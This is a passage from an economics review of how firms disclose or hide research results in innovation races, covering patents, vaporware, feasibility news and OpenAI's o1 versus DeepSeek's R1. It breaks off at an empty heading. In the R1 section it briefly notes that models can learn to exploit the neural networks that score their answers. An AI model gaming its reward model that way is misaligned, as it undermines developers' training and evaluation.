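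The leader therefore gains from disclosure only under narrow conditions. The follower must doubt that the leader will continue, and must be close enough to quitting that learning of the leader's commitment would make it quit. If everyone already assumes the leader is committed, the leader has no reason to disclose in Gill's model. Spillovers must also be low, unless costs are so high that the follower would quit no matter how much the disclosure helped it. Gill cites a similar result by the economist Jos Jansen, in which a firm with low research costs may reveal them so that its rival invests less, but only if the rival learns little from the disclosure.

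### Disclosing part of a large innovation

In Gill's model, the leader must disclose its whole result or nothing, but real firms can try to reveal just enough to discourage a rival. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models a leader that has found a cheaper way to make a product and can choose how much of the method to reveal. The follower can use whatever the leader reveals, although it may have to pay damages if the leader has a patent. The leader wants the follower to know that the leader's costs are low, because the follower will then produce less.

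Suppose the old method costs 60 per unit and customers would stop buying at a price of 100. A follower that had only the old method would leave the market if it knew the leader's cost was below 20. But a leader with a cost of 10 can't easily prove it. If it reveals a method that lowers the cost to 45, the follower learns only that the leader's cost is 45 or less, since any firm with costs that low could have revealed the same method. To prove its cost is below 20, the leader would have to reveal a method that achieves this, and the follower could then use that method to stay in business. Anton and Yao find that unless patents offer strong protection, the leader cannot force the follower out, no matter how large the innovation is.

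The leader can still persuade the follower to produce less, and how much it reveals depends on the size of its advance. Say that a follower that copies a patented method expects to pay 20 percent of its revenue in damages. The equilibrium then looks like this:

| Leader's new cost (old cost: 60) | Does it patent? | Cost the follower could reach with what it reveals | Does the follower copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
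| 50 | Yes | 50 | No |
| 30 | Yes | 40.5 | Yes, and it risks damages |
| 10 | No | About 44 | Yes, free of charge |

The leader with a cost of 50 can reveal everything, because the follower would save too little by copying to risk paying damages. The leader with a cost of 30 holds something back, and the follower uses what is revealed much as if it had bought a licence. The leader with a cost of 10 gives up the patent and any damages, which a firm with a smaller advantage could not afford to do. This sacrifice helps convince the follower that the leader's costs are very low, so the leader can reveal a smaller part of its method than the other two would, even though its advance is the largest.

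Anton and Yao's results differ from those of Lichtman and colleagues mainly because of the kind of proof available. A leader that can demonstrate a working machine privately can prove its strength without revealing how to build it. If only the method itself would convince the follower, the leader has to reveal it to discourage the follower, which also makes the follower stronger.

Anton and Yao give the Ford Motor Company as a possible example. While Ford was introducing the moving assembly line between 1913 and 1915, it let journalists write about its unpatented methods in detail, and one series of articles became a 440-page book. The articles left out some of what a rival would have needed to know. Glaeser and Landsman (2019), in *Deterrent Disclosure*, add that the assembly line cut the time to build some components by almost 90 percent, and that Henry Ford allowed no articles about the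 new plant until he was ready. More than a decade later, Ford's closest competitor on price still charged almost 30 percent more. Henry Ford may well have wanted to deter competitors, as both papers suggest, but admiring articles about his factory were also good publicity for his cars.

### Announcing a patent before the patent office does

A firm can announce that it has applied for a patent without describing the invention. The patent office usually keeps the application secret for the first 18 months, so rivals may not otherwise know it exists. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that decides whether to make such an announcement while a follower decides whether to start its own research.

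The announcement lowers what the follower can gain from research. If the leader has nothing new, a successful follower gets ahead of it. If the leader already has the technology, the follower could license it, so success saves the follower at most a licence fee. In the model, the leader's success can also make the follower more optimistic about its own project, which works against the leader.

With Angenendt and Ganglmair's figures, a firm earns 3 if it alone has the new technology, 2 if both firms have it and 1 if neither does. Research costs the follower one third, and a licence costs 1.5. The patent has a 50 percent chance of holding up, and if it does, the follower's own version has a 50 percent chance of infringing it. Successful research therefore saves the follower only 0.375 on average, a quarter of the licence fee.

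Suppose the two projects are only loosely related. The follower initially gives both the leader and itself a 50 percent chance of success. It expects research to bring in about 0.51, more than it costs, and goes ahead. After the leader announces its success, the follower raises its estimate of its own chance to 60 percent but expects to save only 0.225, so it gives up the project. If the projects were very similar, the leader's success could make the follower optimistic enough to start the research the announcement was meant to prevent.

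In this example, deterrence spares the leader an expected loss of 0.225 in licence fees, which is small compared with the profit of about 3 it makes from the product in the meantime. Announcing may also reduce that profit, depending on how firms compete. If they compete mainly through how much they produce, the leader gains when rivals know it has better technology, because they cut their output. If they compete mainly on price, rivals may respond by cutting their prices. In that case, the leader should announce only if secrecy would have raised its profit in the meantime by less than 7.5 percent.

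To test the model, Angenendt and Ganglmair collected 1,797 American press releases from 2015 to 2021 announcing pending patents. At least one firm made such an announcement in 35 percent of the industries where firms seemed to compete on output, compared with 30 percent of those where they seemed to compete on price. Announcements were also less common in industries where firms sold similar products, which the study treats as a sign that their research is similar. Both results fit the model, but they don't show whether any follower gave up its research because of an announcement. The analysis also doesn't adjust for the number of firms in an industry, and an industry with more firms has more chances to produce at least one press release.

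Glaeser and Landsman come closer to testing deterrence itself. They studied 206,636 successful applications that public companies filed with the US patent office between late 2000 and 2006. A company could ask the office to publish an application before the deadline, and many did. On average, the office published after 446 days, though the companies could have waited 949.

Companies with more competitors published sooner. Those in industries one standard deviation more concentrated than average waited about three months longer. To check whether competition was the cause, Glaeser and Landsman looked at changes in import tariffs. Companies published sooner when lower tariffs exposed them to more foreign competition, and waited longer when tariffs rose. They also waited longer to publish patents that later inventors cited often, which suggests that they worried about spillovers.

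Companies might publish early to find licensees rather than to deter rivals. Glaeser and Landsman reasoned that licensing would make competitors' products more alike and deterrence less alike. They found that products were less alike if the company had published early, measured three years after the first annual report that followed the patent's approval. The effect is small, with a doubling of the time between publication and approval associated with a fall in similarity of about 1 percent. A rival that moves its products away from a patent may also still be pursuing the research.

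These findings fit poorly with Gill's model, in which strong competition often makes disclosure unnecessary. One likely reason is that Gill's leader has an unfinished project that rivals can build on, while the companies in the data had a finished invention and were seeking legal protection for it. The two empirical studies are also hard to combine. Angenendt and Ganglmair treat similar products as a sign of similar research, but similar products could equally be a sign of strong competition for customers, which Glaeser and Landsman associate with earlier publication. The studies make it plausible that companies announce protected inventions partly to deter competitors, but they are much weaker evidence that a leader can end a research race by publishing an intermediate result.

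### Making a claimed lead believable

A patent application is fairly convincing evidence because an examiner checks it and the patent can protect only what the application discloses. American law also penalises firms that falsely describe a product as patent pending. Most claims about unfinished research have no such backing, so rivals have to decide whether to believe them.

Rivals don't need to be certain that the leader's claim is true to be deterred by it. Take the overconfident follower again, and suppose it has a 20 percent chance of winning if the claim is true and a 60 percent chance if it is false. The follower leaves if it puts its overall chance below 35 percent, which it does if it thinks the claim is at least 63 percent likely to be true. A few firms can therefore bluff successfully if most are honest. If too many bluff, the claims deter nobody, as with the faked demonstrations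 described earlier.

Software firms often announce products long before they can sell them, so there are plenty of claims to study. Gill cites figures that Bayus and his co-authors published in 2001 on 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Sixty percent went on sale at least six months after the announcement, and 22 percent at least a year after. Bayus and his co-authors also found that 47 percent were more than three months late. People in the industry call a product "vaporware" if it arrives very late or never.

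Some of these announcements may have been meant to keep competitors out. Competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. But a long delay between announcement and release doesn't prove that a firm was bluffing. Software projects often run late, and a firm may announce a product early to stop customers from buying a rival's in the meantime.

That second motive exposes a weakness in Gill's argument. In the model, even a tiny fee makes a disclosure convincing, because a leader that has given up gains nothing by scaring off its rival. But a firm that already sells an older product does gain, because it keeps its customers for longer. Gill notes that publishing in *Research Disclosure*, a journal that firms use for this purpose, cost $120 a page. That fee would not stop such a firm from bluffing. To be believed, the firm has to give evidence that it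 could not produce without a real result, or accept a cost that only a firm with a real result could recover.

Lost sales are one such cost, because customers may stop buying a firm's current product once they hear about the next one. Osborne Computer announced several new models in 1983 when it had only prototypes, and many people blamed its bankruptcy on customers who decided to wait. An honest firm can hope to recover those sales when the new product arrives, but a bluffing firm can't.

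Bluffing can also be costly if the firm misses its own launch date. Hendricks and Singhal found that news of such a delay reduced market value by an average of 5.25 percent across 101 firms. In a model by Bayus and his co-authors, possible antitrust penalties for missed dates help make an early date believable. The threat of penalties may be weak in practice, since the United States has accused several companies of announcing products too early but few have been found guilty.

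A firm that bluffs may also lose credibility. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) treats announcements as "cheap talk", meaning claims that cost nothing to make, and finds that concern for reputation can make such announcements partly informative.

The earlier figures suggest how strong this concern might be. Suppose a firm with a 40 percent chance of winning persuades its rival that it is far ahead. If the rival leaves, the firm's expected gain rises from 5 to 65. If other firms then stop believing it, it can no longer deter them with an honest claim, so its expected gain in each later race that it leads is 45 instead of 65. If later gains count as much as immediate ones, the firm gains by bluffing unless it expects to lead at least three more races. Reputation therefore restrains a firm much more if it competes often than if its whole future depends on a single prize.

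A firm may also tell the truth without the threat of punishment. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established firm that faces a possible competitor and can announce a product it may or may not develop, with no later penalty for bluffing. If the firm is good at forecasting the market and gains a lot from telling customers about the product early, it announces its plans truthfully. If it is good at forecasting but gains little from telling customers, it says nothing even when it plans to develop the product, so a competitor would be wrong to take its silence as a sign of inactivity.

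Some evidence suggests that outsiders can tell a supported claim from a bluff. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, but did not react to those that a firm could easily take back. Rivals with engineers working on the same problem should be at least as hard to fool as investors.

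Even a successful bluff may not work for long. In Gill's model, a follower that quits can't return, but a real one may be able to restart its project when the promised product fails to appear. A bluff is most useful against a follower that would lose its team or its funding by leaving.

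## When news of a success draws rivals in

In most of the models so far, the follower knows that the goal is achievable and is unsure only whether it will get there first. If the follower also doubts that the goal is achievable, a leader's success is feasibility news, meaning evidence that it is. This news can draw the follower into the race, whereas a disclosure in Gill's model can make the follower quit.

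Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991) models a race in which no firm knows the true success rate, and what one firm learns about it applies to its rival too. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, the other falls behind and becomes less likely to win. But the firm that is behind also learns that the project may be easier than it feared, and Choi sums up its reasoning as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be larger. Choi suggests that this could help explain why firms shelve innovations, presumably because using an innovation shows rivals that it works.

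Jansen (1999), in *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race*, gives superconductivity as the classic example. IBM's 1986 breakthrough set off a race for further advances. Jansen argues that a firm that expects many rivals to join the race in this way may prefer to hide good news.

### The same announcement on two projects

A made-up example shows how one announcement can have opposite effects. A follower is considering two projects, one familiar and one doubtful, each with a prize of 100 and a cost of 35. Everyone knows that the familiar project is possible but fairly hard. The follower would win it 40 percent of the time if level with the leader, and 30 percent of the time if one stage behind. The doubtful project is either easy or impossible, and the follower thinks these equally likely. If it is easy, those chances are 50 percent and 40 percent.

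The leader now proves that it has finished the first stage, which also proves that the project is possible. Until then, the follower assumed the firms were level.

| | Familiar project | Doubtful project |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's belief that it is possible, before | 100% | 50% |
| Follower's belief that it is possible, after | 100% | 100% |
| Follower's chance of winning, before | 40% | 25% |
| Follower's chance of winning, after | 30% | 40% |
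| Follower's expected gain, before | 5 | −10 |
| Follower's expected gain, after | −5 | 5 |
| Follower's response | Quits | Enters |

Doubt alone doesn't produce this reversal, because the news brings in a follower only if the project, once known to be possible, is worth pursuing from behind. If the doubtful project had turned out to be only as promising as the familiar one, the follower would have stayed out even after the announcement.

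Let q be the follower's initial belief that the doubtful project is possible. The follower's chance of winning is 50 percent times q before the announcement and 40 percent afterwards, so the news encourages any follower with q below 80 percent. A follower with q below 70 percent would have stayed out without the news but now enters.

Without a rival, the leader would have been sure to win the doubtful project and would have netted 65. Against the follower, it has a 60 percent chance of winning and expects to net 25, which is 40 less. A disclosure can therefore reduce the leader's chance of winning even when it reveals nothing about the leader's method (s = 0).

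Weaker evidence would do less harm. The follower enters only if it is at least 87.5 percent sure that the project is possible. Starting from even odds, it needs evidence that is at least seven times as likely to appear if the project is possible as if it is not. A vague claim won't meet that standard, but it won't convince anyone that the leader is ahead either. If the leader proves its lead to deter rivals, it also shows them that the project is possible.

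### Waiting for a rival to lose heart

Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, find that as time passes without a success, firms become more pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. A leader that has succeeded in secret can therefore wait for its rival to give up.

Choi assumes that firms see each other's successes immediately, whereas Song and Zhao let firms hide them. In Song and Zhao's model, the first stage of a project may be impossible, and each firm pays a running cost while it works on it. A firm that discloses a solution collects the first-stage reward, or half of it if its rival has also found a solution. Both firms can then work on the final product, and the first to finish it collects another reward. Neither firm can see whether the other has quit.

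In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm discloses a solution it finds early, hides one it finds later, and leaves if it has found nothing by a deadline. In Song and Zhao's numerical example, the firms start 80 percent sure that the first stage is possible. If it is, each firm solves it at a rate of 1 a year (taking a year as the unit of time) and then completes the final product at a rate of 0.5 a year. The first-stage reward is 1, the final reward is 0.2, and first-stage research costs 0.8 a year. Firms disclose solutions found in the first five weeks or so and hide those found in the next ten. A firm with no solution then leaves, although it is still about 73 percent sure that the first stage is possible.

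Hiding becomes more attractive as the rival's deadline approaches, because a rival without a solution has less time left to find one. For a firm that has just found a solution, hiding and disclosing are worth the same if the rival secretly has one too, so the choice matters only if the rival has none. In that case, disclosing earns the first-stage reward and, on average, half the final one, for a total of 1.10. Hiding earns the full 1.20 if the rival quits or the firm finishes the product first, but only 0.60 on average if the rival finds its own solution in the meantime.

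| Time until the rival would quit | 1 year | 6 months | 10 weeks | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of hiding the solution | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Value of disclosing it | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A year before the deadline, the rival has plenty of time to find a solution, so the firm does better to secure the first-stage reward by disclosing. Near the deadline, the rival is unlikely to find one, and disclosure would let a competitor stay when it was about to leave.

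Let A and B be the first-stage and final rewards, and h and m the rates at which a firm completes the two stages. Firms then hide their solutions for a period of

ln[h(A + B)/(hA − mB)]/(h + m).

The cost of research doesn't appear in this formula. If that cost falls from 0.8 to 0.2, firms keep going for about a year and a half, until they are only 18 percent sure that the first stage is possible, but the period of secrecy still lasts ten weeks. Firms never disclose if mB is at least as large as hA, which at these rates means that the final product is worth at least twice the first-stage reward. Early disclosure therefore depends on a substantial reward for the intermediate result.

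The same figures suggest what would happen if a leader could prove its success without revealing the solution or claiming the first-stage reward. A rival that kept working would find its own solution at a rate of 1 a year, and could then expect a payoff of 0.60. If the work cost 0.8 a year, the rival would quit at once, even though it now knew that the first stage was possible. If it cost 0.2 a year, the rival would stay, however long it had already failed. Proving only that the first stage is possible therefore hurts the leader most when rivals can afford to continue and would otherwise quit only because they doubted it was possible.

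Secrecy can also come before disclosure. Song and Zhao describe a model by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti in which a solution gains value as its discoverer works on it. Firms in that model keep a new result secret until it has matured, then publish it.

Secrecy that benefits a leader may also harm society. Moscarini and Squintani (2007) study a winner-takes-all race in which each firm has private information about the success rate. They find that pessimistic firms leave too early, and conclude that secrecy slows innovation.

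### Publishing failures

If successes attract rivals, a leader might hope to drive them away by publishing its failures. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) study news of failures in *Information disclosure in preemption races*. In their model, several firms consider a project that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. A firm's own research can produce a failure only if the project is bad, so the firm grows more confident the longer it goes without one. The first firm to invest takes all the revenue.

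When firms hide their failures, a firm that invests first has reason to worry that its rivals held back because they had learned the project was bad. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it makes firms wait longer to invest. Suppose investing costs 70, a good project earns 100, each of two firms initially thinks the project has a 50 percent chance of being good, and failures on a bad project arrive at a rate of 0.8 a year. The firms invest after about six months if both publish their failures, but wait at least 13 months if neither does. Competition eliminates their expected profit in both cases.

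If one firm publishes all its failures and the other publishes none, the secretive firm can expect to make about 8.6 and the open firm nothing, because the secretive firm learns from both firms' research and the open firm only from its own. Publishing a failure may well drive a rival out, but only from a project that the publisher already knows is worthless. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger, which found that drug companies became more likely to drop a project after a rival with similar technology left the race, even though they then faced less competition.

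Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that reports of failure that nobody can check carry no information, for the same reason that easily faked demonstrations don't. Jansen finds that when rivals can verify what firms have learned, firms that share either very little or very much of their revenue disclose everything they have learned, because they cannot credibly conceal it. In a race with little revenue sharing, a firm with bad news would presumably reveal it to discourage its rivals, so they would take silence as a sign of good news.

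In Song and Zhao's model, a firm that has not solved the first stage can't prove that it hasn't. A rival therefore can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a success or has none, which makes it easier for a leader to keep a success secret.

### Deterrence without doubt

Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021) models a race in which conditions look ideal for an announcement that deters rivals. Both firms know they can reach the goal, which takes two breakthroughs, and a firm can prove its first breakthrough with a capability disclosure alone. Kocourek's examples include SpaceX's rocket launches.

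Even so, firms often keep quiet, because the news discourages only a rival that has not yet made its own breakthrough. A rival that has made one works harder, as firms do when they are level in Grossman and Shapiro's race. In Kocourek's equations for firms that can see each other's progress, a firm without a breakthrough cuts its effort by about 29 percent when its rival makes one, while a firm that already has one raises its effort by about 48 percent. These figures assume a cost of effort, discount rate and prize that put the difficulty index described below at 0.1. A firm that reveals its breakthrough also puts itself at a disadvantage, because its rival will never reveal a breakthrough in return.

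The index measures how difficult the research is. It equals the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises, multiplied by the discount rate and divided by the prize. Kocourek finds that firms never reveal a breakthrough if the index is below about 0.111, and reveal it immediately if the index is above about 0.171. Between those values, a firm may delay, hoping the other will reveal its breakthrough first. On a difficult project, the rival has probably not made its breakthrough yet and won't for some time, so the news is more likely to discourage it.

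But firms are also most likely to doubt that they can reach the goal when the research is difficult. Kocourek's model omits this doubt, and including it could reverse the result for the projects where announcing looks most attractive. Announcing to deter rivals is safest when research is slow and expensive but everyone already agrees that it can succeed.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

A recent case involves two AI models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI announced one of them, o1, on September 12, 2024, and released an early version the same day. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 scored 74.4 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American exam for strong high school mathematicians. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had scored at most about 12 percent.

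The announcement also disclosed part of the method. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve o1's reasoning. Its charts showed o1's score rising steadily with more training and with more time to think. But OpenAI did not explain the training algorithm, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the full reasoning. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers had to pay for reasoning they couldn't see.

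OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which made distillation harder because rivals could not simply train their own models on it. This lowered s, but it could not conceal that the approach worked. OpenAI could hardly have kept that secret without shelving the model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025, and it scored 79.8 percent on the same exam. R1 had open weights, so anyone could download the model's parameters and run or modify it. Users had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek’s R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM*.

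*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm reinforced those that earned above-average rewards. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and the required format, without first training the model on human-written examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Guo and colleagues also warn that models can learn to exploit the neural networks that developers often use to score answers, so rivals learned of an approach to avoid as well as one that worked. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the version published in *Nature* in September 2025, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

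The dates are consistent with o1 having prompted R1. DeepSeek's researchers almost certainly saw the announcement, and they would have seen from OpenAI's charts that further spending on this kind of training was likely to pay off. DeepSeek built R1 on a model it had released in December 2024, so much of R1's training may have taken place after OpenAI's announcement.

But DeepSeek was already working in this direction. Its researchers had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and had used it to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's news could have led DeepSeek to start the project or to spend more on one already under way, or it could have had no effect.

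It is also unclear how much OpenAI's models shaped R1 technically. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have picked up some of their abilities indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such material in the final phase of the base model's training. Even if those answers helped, that would be evidence of a spillover from OpenAI's products, not evidence that news of o1's success changed DeepSeek's plans.

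We can't tell from this episode whether the o1 announcement led DeepSeek to build R1, because every laboratory could read it on the same day and there is no similar company that missed the news to compare with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's internal plans would be better evidence. If it sharply increased its budget for reasoning research soon after September 12, the news that such a model was feasible would be a likely reason. If it had already committed the people and computing power for R1 that summer, o1 probably had little to do with the decision.

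## Publishing to change what rivals work on

A follower that reads a leader's results can carry on as before or quit, but it can also delay its own research until there is something to copy, or switch to another method or problem. Some of these changes help the leader even though the follower stays in the race.

### Getting a rival to wait

*Some Like It Free* (Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky, 2012) studies a leader that gives away part of its technology without getting a fee or new customers. The leader can still gain, because the follower may decide to wait and copy instead of developing the technology at the same time.

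The argument depends on hurrying being expensive. Intel's 386 processor took 48 months and cost $200 million to develop, and by one estimate, finishing two weeks sooner would have added $8.6 million. In the model, a firm that takes T years pays

rZ²/(e^(rT) − 1),

where r is the discount rate and Z the size of the job. If Z is 9.5 and r is 10 percent a year, finishing in ten years costs about 5.3 and finishing in five costs about 13.9.

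At the start, the leader commits to revealing a share s of its technology. The follower then chooses whether to work in parallel without help or wait until the leader finishes, when only 1 − s of the job remains.

Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky illustrate this with two equally capable firms. Each earns 2 a year while neither has the technology. If only one has it, that firm earns 4 a year and its rival earns 1.9. Once both have it, each earns 3. The profits below are present values based on these figures, and each firm would make 20 if neither developed the technology.

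| Share the leader reveals | None | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's choice | Works in parallel | Waits and copies | Waits and copies |
| Leader finishes after | 11.1 years | 12.2 years | 13.6 years |
| Follower finishes after | 23.6 years | 29.1 years | 23.6 years |
| Leader's profit | 21.21 | 21.58 | 21.08 |
| Follower's profit | 19.77 | 19.82 | 20.12 |

By revealing 10 percent, the leader gets about 17 years alone with the technology instead of about 12. The follower accepts the delay because copying lowers its costs and because the leader also takes longer to finish. The leader takes longer because finishing early is worth less when it also lets the follower start copying early.

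In this example, if the leader reveals less than about 6 percent, the follower works in parallel anyway. If the leader reveals more than about 24 percent, it loses more from faster copying than it gains from the delay.

The leader must also commit to disclosure before the follower decides whether to wait. Once the follower has waited, the leader does best to reveal nothing, which would raise its profit to 21.85. A follower that expects this won't wait, so the leader needs a contract or a record of keeping such promises.

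The follower may do better if it can't copy everything. If it could, the leader would have no period alone after finishing, and would take 30 years to finish. The follower does best when it can copy about 79 percent, because the leader then finishes after about 20 years. The follower makes 20.80 in that case, instead of 20.50. Pacheco-De-Almeida and Zemsky (2007), in *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, had already found that imitators sometimes gain from being worse at absorbing other firms' knowledge.

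Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky's main example of a leader is Intel. Before the Pentium, Intel shared its chip designs, and its competitor AMD waited and imitated them. When Intel stopped sharing, AMD started developing its own chips in parallel, which Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky believe hurt Intel's profits. But Intel had another reason to share in the early years, because IBM wanted a second supplier for the processors in its personal computers. With only one pair of firms, we also can't separate the effect of sharing from the effects of other changes in the chip market.

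The assumption that hurrying raises costs fits poorly with evidence from at least one industry. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) examined 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and found that only 12 percent would have cost more to finish faster. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. In the earlier model, no firm would work so slowly that speeding up saved money. Cutting a four-year project to two years may still be very expensive, but a follower that can speed up cheaply has less reason to wait for free help.

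### Telling a rival which path to take

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop the same product. Each firm can develop it with existing technology or first look for a faster technology. Covid vaccine makers faced this choice. Oxford-AstraZeneca used viral vectors, which doctors had already used against Ebola, while Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used mRNA, which needed more groundwork but made development faster.

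Suppose the product takes four years on average to develop with today's technology. Finding the faster technology takes 20 months on average, and developing the product with it takes another year. Both firms start by looking for the faster technology, because that route takes 32 months on average instead of 48.

Once the leader finds the new technology, a follower that keeps looking for it has a 37.5 percent chance of finding it before the leader finishes the product, and an even chance of winning if it does, so it wins 18.75 percent of the time. If the follower goes back to today's technology, it wins 20 percent of the time. A follower that knows about the breakthrough therefore goes back, which Kim and Poggi call the fall-back strategy.

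For the general rule, let k be the hazard of completing the product with today's technology, f the hazard with the faster one, and g the hazard of finding the faster one. The follower's choice depends on

gf(1/k − 1/g − 1/f).

If this value is above f, the follower keeps looking after the leader's breakthrough. If it is between k and f, the follower falls back. If it is below k, neither firm looks for the faster technology at all, assuming they can't patent it. In the example, k is 0.25, f is 1 and g is 0.6, which makes the value 0.8.

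A leader that announced its breakthrough would therefore hurt itself, even if it revealed nothing about the method. Its chance of winning would fall from 81.25 percent to 80 percent, because the news would save the follower from wasting its time. If the leader keeps quiet, the follower never becomes suspicious enough to change course. The follower puts the chance that the leader has the technology below 60 percent however long the race lasts, since a leader that had it would probably have finished by now.

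A patent complicates the choice because its owner can sell a licence. In Kim and Poggi's model, the owner makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it charges the most the follower will pay. If each firm's running cost is 1 a year and the prize is 100, the fee is 30.3 and the leader can expect a total of 79.8 from patenting and licensing. It can expect 80.4 from hiding the technology, provided it may keep using it even if the follower later finds and patents it. If the prize is 40, patenting is slightly better, with an expected 31.8 compared with 31.7 from hiding.

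A licence lets the firms finish sooner and saves them about 0.6 in combined running costs, whatever the prize. But a follower that knows about the breakthrough can demand better terms for a licence, because its best alternative has improved by about 1.25 percent of the prize. This harm to the leader grows with the prize and cancels out the saving at a prize of 49. Above that, the leader hides the breakthrough.

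Secrecy harms society by delaying the product. On average, the product arrives six months after the breakthrough if the leader licenses the technology and nearly ten months after if the leader hides it.

Hiding also requires strong protection for earlier users. In the example, the leader patents first, however large the prize, unless it is at least 89 percent sure of keeping its right to use the technology if the follower patents it. The leader also patents if the follower would keep looking no matter what it learned, since the news then does no harm.

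These results imply that true information is a poor tool for steering a rival in a race for a single prize. The information helps the follower choose better, and apart from any cost savings, whatever the follower gains, the leader loses. To benefit, the leader needs the follower to move to something the leader doesn't want for itself.

### Crowding into the same problem

Publishing can change what rivals work on when they have different problems to choose from. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) argue in *On the Direction of Innovation* that competition puts too many researchers on the most rewarding problems. A researcher who joins a popular problem counts the whole chance of solving it first as a gain, but part of that chance is taken from the researchers already working on it.

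Suppose one problem is worth 100 and another 50. A researcher working alone has a 40 percent chance of solving either one, while two working on the same problem have a 55 percent chance of solving it. If both choose the more valuable problem, each expects to gain 27.5. Neither switches to the other problem, where the expected gain is only 20, even though together they would produce 60 by splitting up and only 55 by competing. In a rough calculation for a whole economy, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the best allocation could be worth up to about 20 percent more than the competitive one. They expect much larger losses once they allow for researchers moving between problems. Patents don't solve this, because nobody owns a problem before solving it.

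In the example, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 27.5 to 40 if the rival left the valuable problem. The leader can get the rival to switch by showing that the other problem is worth more than about 69, or by proving a lead large enough to cut the rival's chance of success on the valuable problem from 27.5 percent to below 20 percent.

Publishing a success on the valuable problem can easily draw rivals toward it, since the success may show that the problem is easier than people thought. A leader that wants rivals to work elsewhere should publish what it knows about problems it doesn't intend to work on. Glaeser and Landsman's evidence on early patent publication is consistent with rivals sometimes moving away, though it covers only finished inventions.

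### Misleading and selective publication

A leader may also steer its rivals by misleading them. *Using patents to mislead rivals* (Langinier, 2005) models an innovator that knows how far its innovation can be improved and a rival that sees only whether the innovator patents it. Langinier shows that the innovator may decide whether to patent in order to mislead the rival.

Suppose, for example, that trying to improve an innovation would cost the rival 35 and give it an even chance of a prize worth 100, but only if the innovation can be improved at all. A rival that knew it could be improved would expect to gain 15 and would go ahead. But if innovators patent everything and 60 percent of their innovations can be improved, the rival can't tell from a patent whether an innovation is one of them. It would expect to lose 5 by trying, so it wouldn't try to improve any of them. It would start trying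 if the share rose above 70 percent.

The innovator in this example relies on other firms' dead ends to hide its own opportunity. It tells no lies, so the tactic is harder to punish than a false product announcement.

Firms can also use selective revealing to draw rivals closer to their own work. *Cui bono?* (Alexy, George and Salter, 2013) describes firms that reveal chosen pieces of knowledge to change how others collaborate with them. One of the paper's keywords is "induced isomorphism", roughly the idea that a firm can get others to become more like itself. If other firms build on its designs, their later work is more likely to fit its products. The paper also sets out limits on how far competitors will reciprocate. A rival that takes the knowledge and gives nothing back gets the same help as it would from an ordinary spillover.

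A computer simulation in *Performance Consequences of Selective Revealing*, by Alexy, Hausberg and Spaeth, supports part of this. It shows that revealing can help a firm dominate a technology's development path, but any benefit depended heavily on volunteers who improved the firm's products. A leader whose readers are all competitors has no such volunteers, so it may gain little from wide adoption of its design.

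### Publishing failed attempts

Bobtcheff and colleagues model failures in a single project that is good or bad for everyone. When a problem has several possible solutions, rivals who learn of a failure can switch to another approach instead of leaving the race.

Suppose there are five approaches, exactly one works, and each takes six months to try. The leader has tried two without success, and its rival is about to start. If the leader publishes nothing, it has a 70 percent chance of finding the working approach first (counting a tie as half a win), because the rival may waste time on the two that failed. If it publishes both failures, each firm's chance is 50 percent. Publishing cuts the rival's expected search from 18 months to 12 but does not shorten the leader's.

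Failed attempts can therefore be worth hiding even when they contain nothing anyone could sell. The leader would gain by publishing one only if the rival drew the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the leader knows that one approach works but needs a trick, and it publishes an early trial that failed without the trick. A rival that concludes the approach doesn't work will try the other four first and take 24 months to reach it. But publishing the trial risks the leader's credibility and reveals that the leader once thought the approach worth trying.

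Published failures may also affect how adventurous rivals are. *Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes* describes firms that learn from earlier successes and failures and choose between extending the frontier and working within an existing niche. If most published failures come from the frontier, rivals may retreat to what already works, which may well be the leader's own niche.

### An experiment with open and closed results

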